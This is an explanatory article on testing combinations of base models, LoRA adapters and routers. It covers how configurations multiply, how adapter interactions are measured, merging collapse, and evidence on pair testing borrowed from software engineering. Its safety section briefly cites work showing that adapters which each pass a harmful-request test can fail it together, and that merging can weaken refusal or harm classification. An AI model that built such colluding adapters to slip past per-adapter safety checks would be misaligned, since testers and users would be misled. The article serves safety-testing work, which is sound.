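# Testing combinations of base models, adapters and routers

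## Adapters, routers and the number of configurations

Companies and hobbyists often run a trained language model, called the base model, with one or more adapters. An adapter is a small, separately trained set of weights that changes how the base model behaves while leaving the base model's own weights as they are. One adapter might make the model better at database queries, another at Portuguese. Some systems also have a router, which chooses the adapters for each prompt or sets how much influence each one has.

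Base models, adapters and routers can each be swapped for others, which makes them useful but also makes the system's safety hard to assess. Each safety test covers only one combination. Even a modest pool of adapters yields far more combinations than anyone can test, so testers examine a fraction and have to reason about the rest. Much of the theory comes from software engineers, who faced the same problem earlier in programs with many optional features.

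### What an adapter adds

Nearly all the adapters that matter here are of one type, the LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the technique, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers by which it multiplies the vectors that represent its input. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in these tables. LoRA freezes a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

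W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

The saving is large because the adapter holds r(d + k) numbers where the full matrix holds dk. An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. A rank-6 adapter for that matrix has 6 × 8,192 = 49,152 entries, about 0.3 per cent as many. A complete adapter contains one pair of small matrices for every matrix it modifies. Hu and colleagues made a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and takes up 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions therefore need about 354 gigabytes, where a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes,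 so people make a great many adapters.

### Swapping, merging and routing

The simplest way to use a pool of adapters is swapping, in which the server applies one adapter per request. Because an adapter's contribution is added to the weights, the server can subtract BA and add another adapter's B′A′. The number of models to test grows only linearly, since each new adapter adds one. A pool of 48 adapters gives 49 models, including the base model with no adapter.

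Merging puts several adapters into the base model at once, each with a coefficient. If ΔW stands for one adapter's scaled product (α/r)BA, the merged matrix is

W = W₀ + c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + …

Some methods average the thin matrices first and multiply afterwards, which gives a different model from this formula. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) write out the difference in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. Suppose two adapters each get a coefficient of one half. Merging the weight changes gives half of each adapter. Merging the thin matrices gives a quarter of each, plus a quarter of B₁A₂ and a quarter of B₂A₁, cross terms that neither training run produced. The adapters and their coefficients therefore don't identify a model unless the merging method is also given.

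Routing uses a similar sum, but the coefficients depend on the input instead of being fixed in advance. The router in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) compares each query with a catalogue of known tasks, selects the adapters for the closest few, and weights each adapter by its task's similarity to the query. For any single input, the arithmetic is the same as in a merge.

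Which of these uses a tester has to worry about depends on the serving software, the program that runs the model and answers requests. Two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, are built around swapping. In vLLM's documentation, *LoRA Adapters*, a request specifies its adapter as if it were a separate model. The section on models that also take images or sound limits each prompt to one adapter. If a prompt contains two kinds of input and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither. SGLang can process requests for different adapters in the same batch, but each input is assigned only one adapter. Because each answer depends on at most one adapter, eight adapters in use on one graphics card do not count as a combination of eight.

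According to the documentation that Debian distributes with the llama.cpp server, a request can list adapters with a scale for each, such as 0.5 and 1.1. By default, the server applies every loaded adapter at scale 1, so an operator who loads three adapters and changes nothing else is running a three-way merge, perhaps unintentionally. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, by contrast, activating one adapter disables the others, which stay in memory, and a separate command enables them all. Only the active adapters, not all the loaded ones, count towards a combination. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* describes LoRAX, which merges several adapters per request with weights that the user sets. The mistral.rs document *LoRA and X-LoRA adapters* describes routing by a learned component that reweights the loaded adapters, by default at every token.

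Even if a server only swaps adapters, the number of configurations may not stay linear. Hugging Face's *Model merging* describes tools that combine adapters into a new one with its own name. If a user saves the merged adapter in the usual format, the server can load it like any other.

### Configurations and what it means to test one

The pool is the set of all adapters that a system or its users can load. A configuration is one complete choice of base model, active adapters, coefficients and router setting, plus the merge method if the software offers several. This definition has to refer to the actual weights rather than their names, because vLLM can replace an adapter with updated weights under the same name while the server is running, and earlier test results then no longer apply to the configuration in use.

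To test a configuration, a tester runs it on a set of prompts and measures how often it shows a particular behaviour. For safety, the measure is often the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the configuration answers instead of refusing. If a configuration answers 6 of 200 harmful requests, its estimated rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and part from randomness in the model's output. Zangooei and colleagues, whose adapters turn a small model into a judge of other models' responses, ran each judge ten times on the same test items. One judge's score had a mean of 71.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while another judge, for a different criterion, had a mean of 94.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

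The measured rate is then compared with a limit. If the limit is 5 per cent, a configuration fails when it answers 11 or more of the 200 requests. Under this rule, a configuration with a true rate of 6 per cent will wrongly pass about one time in three, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent will wrongly fail about 4 per cent of the time. Using more prompts reduces both errors but increases the amount of testing proportionally. The limit remains arbitrary however many prompts are used, because configurations with true rates of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent behave almost identically but should receive opposite verdicts.

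### Counting a pool of 48

Dhasade and colleagues trained 48 rank-6 adapters for Llama 2, each for a different language task.

Let users activate any adapters they like, up to three at a time, with all coefficients fixed at 1 and no router. There is one configuration without adapters and there are 48 with one. Pairs number 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128, and triples 48 × 47 × 46 / 6 = 17,296. The total for this free-choice system is

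1 + 48 + 1,128 + 17,296 = 18,473.

More than nine in ten of these are triples. At 200 prompts each, testing them all takes about 3.7 million responses. A well-funded laboratory could manage that for a small model, but it would then have to interpret the results. If every one of the 18,473 configurations had a harmless true rate of 3 per cent, the test above would still flag about 740 of them as failures purely by chance.

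Now organise the same pool differently. Divide it into four slots of 12, say for language, subject, format and tone, and let every configuration take exactly one adapter from each. That gives 12⁴ = 20,736 selections, hardly more than before. But the operator also keeps three versions of the base model, the original and two compressed copies on which the same adapters run, and the router that weights the four adapters has four settings. The slot system then has

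12⁴ × 3 × 4 = 248,832

configurations, which at 200 prompts each means about 50 million responses. The slots do rule some things out: two adapters for tone can never be active together, and only 864 of the 1,128 pairs can occur at all. What drives the number up is a pair of options that look minor on a settings page and multiply everything by twelve.

Public pools are much larger. In February 2026, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* reported hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, for many different base models, on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had the most adapters at the time of the experiments, and 958 remained after the researchers removed those with no licence information, unusual features or defective weights. Dhasade and colleagues counted over 2,300 for one version of Llama 2 7B, without that kind of filtering.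 A pool of 10,000 for a single base would be larger than either of these, but it is plausible.

| Adapters in the pool | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1,128 | 17,296 |
| 958 | 458,403 | 146,077,756 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |

A pool of 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million pairs, and testing each pair on 200 prompts would require 10 billion responses. Testing every triple is infeasible, and no plausible fall in the price of computing would make it feasible for long, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of adapters.

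### What makes the space larger or smaller

All these counts treat an adapter as either on or off. Coefficients are real numbers, so strictly speaking any system that lets users set them has infinitely many configurations. Even a coarse grid of four strengths (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for each active adapter raises the free-choice system's count from 18,473 configurations to 1,125,185. Coefficients can also exceed 1. Hugging Face advises that weights above 1.0 typically give better merges of LoRA adapters, and one of its examples uses 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7. Predibase lists four merge methods, three of which also require a setting for the fraction of each adapter's weights to retain.

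Whether all those intermediate values need separate tests depends on how smoothly behaviour changes between them. Zangooei and colleagues merged pairs of adapters with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the weight on the stronger one, and the average scores were 81.3, 83.4 and 86.6. Alone, the weaker adapters averaged 75.9 and the stronger ones 87.9. These results suggest that testing a few weights would describe the whole range quite well. But the adapters in each pair had learned two versions of the same judging task, and the scores are averages over six criteria, so this is a favourable case and a poor guide to how behaviour changes between adapters with unrelated purposes.

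The number of configurations also grows over time. When a developer updates the base model, every configuration built on it becomes a new one, and the old test results are at best indirect evidence of how it behaves. The pool of adapters can change too. vLLM has an optional component that downloads an adapter from the Hub when a request names one the server has not loaded. It downloads only from repositories the operator has listed, but the pool then includes every compatible adapter in them, even those their owners add later. vLLM's documentation describes these remote downloads as insecure and unsuitable for production.

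The strongest limit on the number of configurations is that an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. The product BA must have the same dimensions as W₀, and even when it does, training tuned it to one particular set of frozen weights. Labels do not reliably identify that base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) took 80 public adapters, 40 from each of two model families, and checked whether each suited the base model for which the search had returned it. Six did. Of the adapters that could be loaded, 66 per cent targeted a different base, and a further 18 per cent had weights so close to zero that they would change almost nothing. Counting search results therefore greatly overstates the number of usable adapters. The sample followed the Hub's search ranking rather than a uniform draw, so it describes what a user is likely to pick up more than what the Hub contains.

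Testers cannot rely on the software to reject every incompatible combination. For one class of models, according to vLLM, an adapter will load without an error but produce garbage if the operator declares its layout incorrectly. Such a configuration is useless, but a user can still end up with one.

Users request far fewer configurations than the counts would suggest. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examined requests to a commercial image-generation service, where 77.7 per cent used no adapter, 20.7 per cent used one and 1.6 per cent used several. Usage may differ for text. Even at 1.6 per cent, a million requests would include 16,000 that combine adapters. Some of the requests in the study combined more than a few, with 43 using four adapters, 10 using five and 6 using six. A pool of 48 adapters has 12,271,512 possible combinations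 of six.

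## What it means for adapters to interact

Take a base model that answers 10 per cent of harmful test requests, and two adapters that each raise the rate to 20 per cent when loaded alone. If their effects simply add up, loading both should give 30 per cent: the base rate plus two increases of 10 points. That figure is the additive prediction. The adapters interact if the pair's measured rate departs from it in either direction. Writing S for the score, with subscripts for the adapters loaded,

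interaction = S₁₂ − S₁ − S₂ + S₀

Against a baseline of 30 per cent, a pair of adapters that answers 45 per cent of the requests has an interaction of +15 points. If the pair answers 22 per cent, which is worse than either adapter alone, the interaction is −8 points.

Whether two adapters interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Percentages cannot exceed 100, so multiplying odds often makes more sense than adding percentage points. The base model answers 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and either adapter alone raises this to 20 per cent, or 1 to 4. Adding the two gains predicts 30 per cent for the pair. On the odds scale, each adapter multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the pair's predicted odds are 9 to 16, or 36 per cent. A pair measured at 33 per cent therefore has a positive interaction in percentage points and a negative one in odds. Both calculations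 are legitimate, so a claim that two adapters interact is incomplete unless it names the scale.

Interaction is also harder to measure than a single rate, because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 200 separate requests for each of the four configurations in the example, the 95 per cent margin of error on the interaction is about 11 percentage points either way. Running the same requests through all four configurations usually narrows the margin, but small interactions will still be indistinguishable from noise.

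### Harm without interaction

Two adapters can each pass a test alone and fail it together without interacting. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, the base model's rate is 2 per cent and each adapter's rate is 4 per cent. Each adapter passes alone, but each adds 2 points to the base model's rate, so the additive prediction for the pair is 6 per cent. A pair that matches this prediction fails without any interaction. A tester who records only passes and failures cannot tell this case from an interaction.

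A single defective adapter can also look like interference between several. *Audit Before You Merge* reports that merging four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 21.7 points. One of the four came from the earlier Llama 3. With only adapters that fitted the base model, the loss was 9.2 points, so that one adapter accounted for more than half of the apparent interference.

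In the main experiment on the clean set, adding all four adapters at full strength reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent. Interaction does not account for all of this loss, because three of the six adapter and benchmark combinations the researchers tested with a single adapter also lost accuracy. Halving every coefficient restored GSM8K to 70.5 per cent but HumanEval only to 56.1. For small changes, halving the coefficients halves each adapter's separate effect and cuts the interaction between any two to a quarter, so the effects of weaker merges should generally be closer to additive.

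### Why overlapping weights are a poor guide

Merging adds weights exactly, so it is tempting to think that adapters interact when their weight changes overlap. A stripped-down model with two layers shows why this fails. Let the layers have weights W₁ and W₂. One adapter adds P₁ and P₂ to them and the other adds Q₁ and Q₂. For an input x, the merged output is

(W₂ + P₂ + Q₂)(W₁ + P₁ + Q₁)x

Subtracting the output with each adapter alone from the output with both, then adding back the base model's output, leaves P₂Q₁x + Q₂P₁x. Each term is one adapter's change in the second layer acting on the other adapter's change in the first. Measures of overlap miss both terms because they compare P₁ with Q₁ and P₂ with Q₂. Two adapters could therefore have perpendicular weight changes in every layer and still interact. Real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, which gives adapters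 many more ways to interact.

In practice, nearly all adapters are close to perpendicular to each other. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters, or 11,175 pairs, and found an average cosine of 0.0066, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Differences in how closely the adapters' training documents were related explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in overlap. Because overlap barely changes from pair to pair, it is unlikely to identify the troublesome pairs.

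*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested the overlap theory by comparing ordinary averaging with a merge that respects the directions of the weight changes. If overlapping directions caused the interference, the second method should have scored higher. On pairs of subject adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 0.53 per cent on a factual quiz. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because scores this low leave almost no room to show that one merge is worse than the other.

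Merging works as often as it does because the adapters start from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one base tend to stay in the same low-loss region, so the loss does not rise to a barrier along the straight line between their weights. They also show that the loss of an average of two models exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits the curvature of the loss and θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights. Small adapters keep the distance between those weights small. But the bound is relative to the parents' average loss on a single task, which may already be poor if one parent is good at maths and the other is bad at it.

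### Measuring interaction on a grid

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) made the most careful measurements in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*. They trained adapters for maths, code, general instructions and safety on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, training each one with three random seeds. They then merged two adapters at a time, giving each a coefficient from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This makes a 7 by 7 grid of models, of which 36 are real merges and 13 have at least one coefficient of zero.

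For each prompt, the researchers recorded the model's logits for the first token of its answer. Logits are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. With coefficients α and β, the additive prediction is

ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

This is the four-way comparison from the start of the section, applied to logits. For probabilities, it means multiplying the two single-adapter values and dividing by the base model's value, as in the calculation with odds. The prediction uses each adapter's behaviour measured alone at the same strength as in the merge. If doubling an adapter's strength more than doubles its effect, the single-adapter runs already include this, so it does not count as interaction.

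Next comes the distance between the merged model's probabilities and the predicted ones. Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Let I be its average over 60 prompts and the 36 merges, and let M be the average divergence between the merged model and the base model. The interaction ratio is

R = I / M

or interaction as a share of total change. The researchers also rescaled all the adapters to a common size, since a tiny adapter would look additive merely because it does little.

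| Prompts | Adapters merged | I | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Code | code + maths | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Maths | code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |
| Maths | code + maths | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |

The ratios are averages over the three seeds, so they differ slightly from I divided by M. On code prompts, the ratio for the code and safety merge is 6.0 points higher than for the code and maths merge. On maths prompts, the same models differ by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This null result applies only to the ratio. On maths prompts, the code and safety merge still has 2.4 times as much absolute interaction as the code and maths merge, but it also moves 2.3 times as far from the base model.

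The gap on code prompts also appeared in larger models, at 9.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 4.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B. It was still 4.4 points when the team fine-tuned every weight of a 0.5B model instead of using LoRA.

A high ratio does not mean a bad merge, though. Random weight changes of the same size combined almost additively with the code adapters, with ratios of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The highest average on code prompts, 9.3 per cent, came from merging two adapters trained on the same task with different seeds. Loading two such near-copies together is little cause for concern, yet by this measure they interact more than the code and safety adapters do.

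The study also tested whether the pattern extends to new tasks. Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, the researchers predicted that each would interact strongly with safety or instruction adapters and weakly with maths adapters. They compared each of the four pairs expected to be high with each of the two expected to be low, and all eight comparisons came out in the predicted direction. This is a good result, but the design was small. The p-value was 0.083, the lowest the test could produce because there were only 12 possible ways of assigning the labels.

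The eight successful predictions were for averages over six types of prompt. Within single types, the predictions were right every time on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, half the time on code and three times out of eight on maths. Interaction depends on the prompts as well as the pair of adapters. For example, the merge of the safety and translation adapters had a ratio of 38.7 per cent on summarisation prompts and 3.8 per cent on maths.

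### How the prompt format hides an interaction

The template around a prompt also affects the gap between the two merges. Zhu and colleagues measured a gap of 6.9 points on 60 public code prompts. When they put the same prompts in the Alpaca template, a standard instruction format used for all the adapters' training examples, the gap fell to 0.3 points. In Qwen's own chat template, which the adapters had never seen, it was 12.5 points. The team had predicted that the gap would collapse there too. Because it grew instead, chat formatting in general cannot be the cause of the drop with Alpaca.

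Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator, M. With the training template, each adapter performs its task, which moves the model much further from the base and raised M about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The absolute interaction did not shrink, but it became a small share of a much larger change. With six merged tasks, the same template raised the ratio, so the finding that the template hides interaction applies to pairs and not in general.

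Measuring finished answers did not solve the problem. When the researchers ran the merged models' code and counted the correct programs, the gap was 4.1 points on one benchmark (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and about zero on another. These results are consistent with either no interaction or a fairly large one.

This means a tester can cover a configuration without properly examining it. Suppose a test plan includes the code and safety pair, but every prompt uses the training template. The pair will look almost additive by this measure, even though a user who sends plain text will encounter a much stronger interaction. A record of tested configurations therefore needs to include the prompts and their format. If the free-choice system with 48 adapters has to work in three formats, its 18,473 configurations become 55,419 combinations of configuration and format to test.

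### Merging collapse

The interactions above mostly shift the model's next-token probabilities by a few per cent. Some merges fail far more visibly. Every adapter works on its own task, but the merged model can no longer do one or more of those tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) call this merging collapse in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They measure the loss on each task by dividing the merged model's score by the score of that task's own adapter, then subtracting one.

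From 64 public LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, they drew 25 random groups of eight and merged each group. Two-thirds of the groups lost more than 30 per cent on their worst task, and only one group stayed within 10 per cent of the original scores on every task. Judging a group by the worst of its eight tasks is a demanding standard. In one group, simple averaging changed the scores on seven tasks by between −16.5 and +17.0 per cent, but the score on the eighth fell by 78 per cent. Across the groups, results varied greatly by task but not detectably by merging method.

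Some of this loss may come from dilution. Averaging eight adapters gives each a coefficient of one eighth, so performance will drop on a task that needs its adapter at full strength, even if the other seven have no effect. *Will it Merge?* (2026) is consistent with this, as it reports smaller losses on tasks that the base model already did well. To separate dilution from interference, a tester would have to score each adapter alone at one eighth of its strength.

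To find out what correlates with collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B models by five methods. They compared the losses with four measures of weight conflict, such as how often two models change the same weight in opposite directions. None of the four correlated significantly with the loss under any method. They also compared the models' hidden states, the internal vectors a model computes while producing an answer, using the last layer and five examples from each task. Distance between hidden states correlated with the loss under four of the five methods, with p-values of 0.006 or below. These p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence because the 28 pairs reuse the same eight models, but the difference from the weight-conflict results is still large.

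The reason is that weight conflict counts every disagreement equally, even if no prompt uses the weights involved, whereas hidden states show how the weight changes affect real inputs after all the layers. The distance between hidden states also sets a minimum error for any merge. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, any merged state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the squared error for at least one task is at least Δ²/4. This bound doesn't establish how much error a task can tolerate, since some changes in the hidden state won't affect the answer.

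Zhu tested whether collapse is a large interaction between adapters and found that the adapters' separate shifts, added together, were enough to break the model. The method calculates the interaction in the hidden states, h₁₂ − h₁ − h₂ + h₀, and subtracts it from the merged model as it runs. In a merge whose coding score had collapsed, removing the whole interaction at the last layer did not change the score. In a second kind of collapse, in a 7B model, the same subtraction recovered at most 4 per cent.

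Collapse in these two settings was therefore more like the pair of 4 per cent adapters that add up to 6 than a surprise in the strict sense. But scores may not add up even when changes to the hidden states do. A model's answer can stay the same after one shift and become wrong after two, so a tester who sees only the scores would still find the failure unexpected.

### Safety when people combine ordinary adapters

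Ding (2026) showed in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters that each pass a test of harmful requests can fail it when loaded together. There is limited evidence on how often this happens by accident when people merge adapters only to gain skills.

The most direct evidence, from *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), is reassuring. The paper reports tests of all ten pairwise merges of five ordinary task models, built on Llama 2 in two sizes. The merged models complied with plain harmful requests at an average rate close to zero. Rates cannot be negative, so an average that low limits how high any one pair's rate could be. However, the base models refuse such requests very reliably, so merging could weaken refusal somewhat without the test detecting it.

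Refusal can also survive while another safety behaviour disappears. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tuned versions of a 1B Gemma model, one trained to refuse adversarial prompts and the other to classify how harmful a request is. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of jailbreak prompts, but their accuracy at classifying harm was at most 12.9 per cent. Testing only refusals would have missed this loss. The refusal training had made larger weight changes, which dominated those from the classification training when the models were merged.

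Most other measurements add one adapter to a safety-trained base model. They cannot show how adapters interact, but they provide the separate effects needed for an additive prediction. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave merged models a fixed set of 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. A maths adapter lowered the rate of harmful answers from 20 per cent to as low as 9 on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 17 to as low as 7 on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of this apparent improvement came from the way the judges scored requests about copyright. On Mistral 7B, a maths adapter raised the rate from 48 per cent to between 51 and 65. The same kind of adapter can therefore look harmless on one base model and harmful on another.

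On Qwen, a code adapter gave 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the base, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 requests. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with no harmful purpose, gave 28 per cent, which is harder to attribute to chance. If someone loaded both, the additive prediction would be 24 + 28 − 20 = 32 per cent. A result near that figure would be a safety problem but not evidence of an interaction, since it could be predicted from the adapters' separate effects.

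Blending whole models also produces gradual change. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed models from before and after instruction tuning in varying proportions. Toxicity rose as the share of the untuned model increased, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed flat. No mixture was less safe than the untuned model.

Accidental safety interactions between adapters therefore appear to be uncommon. None of these ordinary merges turned individually safe adapters into a model that freely answered harmful requests. But such interactions may still be too common to ignore. Even if the ten Llama 2 pairs were a random sample, finding no failures among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. A rate of only 1 per cent would mean about 11 bad pairs among the 1,128 in a pool of 48 adapters. Testing pairs would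 also miss any failure that occurs only when three adapters are combined.

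## How many components a failure needs

The value of testing pairs depends on how many components a failure usually needs. Software engineers have counted this for their own systems.

A minimal failing set is a set of components that fails together, though no smaller subset of it does. Its interaction strength is the number of components it contains. Masking occurs when another active component hides a failure. The table gives invented harmful-compliance rates, in per cent, for three pools that each contain adapters A, B and C. The limit is 5 per cent.

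| Adapters loaded | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 12 | 4 |

In pool 1, A and B pass alone and fail together, so they form a minimal failing set of strength 2. All three adapters also fail together, but that set isn't minimal because it contains the failing pair. In pool 2, every pair passes and only the full set fails, so the strength is 3. Pool 3 has the same failing pair as pool 1, but C masks the failure by making the model more cautious, which brings the rate for all three down to 4 per cent. Someone who tested only the three-adapter configuration would wrongly conclude that A and B are safe together.

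Strength depends on the limit as well as on the adapters. Suppose the base model's rate is 2 per cent and each of three adapters adds 1.2 percentage points. The rate is then 3.2 per cent with one adapter, 4.4 with two and 5.6 with all three. With a limit of 5 per cent, the strength is 3, although the adapters don't interact. Lowering the limit to 4 per cent makes the strength 2.

A failed test shows only the maximum number of components the failure needs. If a four-adapter merge fails, the cause could be anywhere from one adapter to all four, and finding the number could mean testing the 14 smaller combinations. The number can also differ between behaviours. The four-adapter merge in *Audit Before You Merge* lost 18 points on programming problems, but its score on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, fell only from 15.4 to 14.2 per cent.

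### Counts from software failures

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. In their example, a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes needs two conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a system that NASA was building to manage scientific data, and compared the results with earlier counts for other software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the percentage of failures that need no more than a given number of conditions, for six kinds of system.

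| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of research as showing that testing pairs exposes over 70 per cent of faults and testing triples about 90 per cent. The share varies widely between systems. Testing every pair would have missed 3 per cent of the medical device failures and 47 per cent of those in the collision-avoidance software. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software,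 whereas the other failures arose naturally.

The maximum of six conditions per failure has held up better than any particular percentage. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) plots ten data sets, and no failure in them needed more than six conditions. NIST's page *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, reports no counterexample since. Among 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93 per cent needed only one condition and none needed more than three.

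Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. For the browser and server, the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary, so some of the high counts may be inflated. The more serious bias is toward low counts, because bug reports include only failures that somebody encountered and managed to explain. A failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur, and few people could reproduce it.

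Exhaustive testing avoids this bias. NIST's 36,626 tests for the Document Object Model, a standard interface to web pages, covered every combination of the chosen input values. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues report that 1,818 tests covering all combinations of four values found all 72 failures. Tests covering all pairs found 27, and tests covering all triples found no more. The maximum was again low, at four values, but pair testing missed well over half of the failures.

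According to what NIST calls the interaction rule, if all failures involve t or fewer factors, testing every combination of t factors is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this does not guarantee finding all defects. Testers don't know t in advance for a new system, so they have to infer it from similar ones.

### Why software failures need few conditions

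The usual explanation starts with branches, the points where a program checks a condition to decide what to do next. Suppose a program runs faulty code only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Testing every pair of values will reach that code, whatever the values of the other variables.

Most branches involve very few variables. Kuhn and colleagues tallied 7,685 branch conditions in the software of five airborne systems. About 74 per cent contained one variable, 20 per cent two, 4.5 per cent three and 1.2 per cent four. The longest contained 19. If faults were spread evenly over branches, 94 per cent of faults would depend on at most two variables, a higher share than in most of the systems in the table.

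*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) explains the difference by accounting for earlier testing. Its model combines the distribution of branch conditions with the share of combinations already tested, and it closely reproduces the observed counts. Testing quickly covers most single values but few four-way combinations, so it removes the simple faults first.

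A simplified calculation with invented testing figures illustrates the effect. It starts with 1,000 faults distributed like the avionics branches. It assumes that testing has covered 95 per cent of single values, 80 per cent of pairs, 50 per cent of triples, 25 per cent of four-way combinations and no larger combinations, and that developers fix every fault the tests reach. About 114 faults remain. Of these, 32 per cent need one condition, 67 per cent at most two, 87 per cent at most three and 94 per cent at most four. The corresponding figures for the web server were 42, 70, 89 and 96 per cent.

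Earlier testing can't be the only reason systems differ. The medical devices were finished products in use, so testing should already have removed most of their simple faults, yet their failures were among the easiest to trigger. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues noted that failures in finished products were no more complex than those in software still in development.

### What changes with adapters

Merged weights have no branch conditions of this kind, where code checks whether A and B are both loaded and then runs a faulty passage. All the active adapters are part of the matrices that process every input, so each one can affect every answer. Neural networks do contain nonlinear steps that act somewhat like switches, and a router chooses between adapters, but the avionics figures don't measure how many adapters it takes to flip such a switch. A low maximum might still hold for adapters, but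 it would need a different explanation and its own evidence.

Kuhn and colleagues draw a related contrast between software tests and traditional experiments, such as crop trials. A software test usually passes or fails, and an interaction changes the path through the program. Traditional experiments measure a continuous quantity, which interactions raise or lower. A harmful-compliance rate is also continuous, and the tester sets the pass mark.

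The software counts also include conditions on the input. If two adapters fail together only on summarisation requests sent as plain text, the failure has strength 2 when only adapters are counted. Software engineers would count four conditions, because they would include the task and the format. Running every pair of adapters on one fixed set of prompts is therefore much weaker than pairwise testing in the software sense.

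Failures can also build up gradually, without needing any specific set of adapters. Suppose the base model answers 2 per cent of harmful requests and every adapter in a pool of 48 adds half a percentage point. Six adapters together reach the 5 per cent limit and any seven exceed it. Each of the 73,629,072 possible sets of seven is a minimal failing set, with a higher strength than any failure in the software studies. A tester could predict all these failures by adding up the adapters' separate effects, but only if they could measure increases of half a point, which are far too small to detect with 200 prompts.

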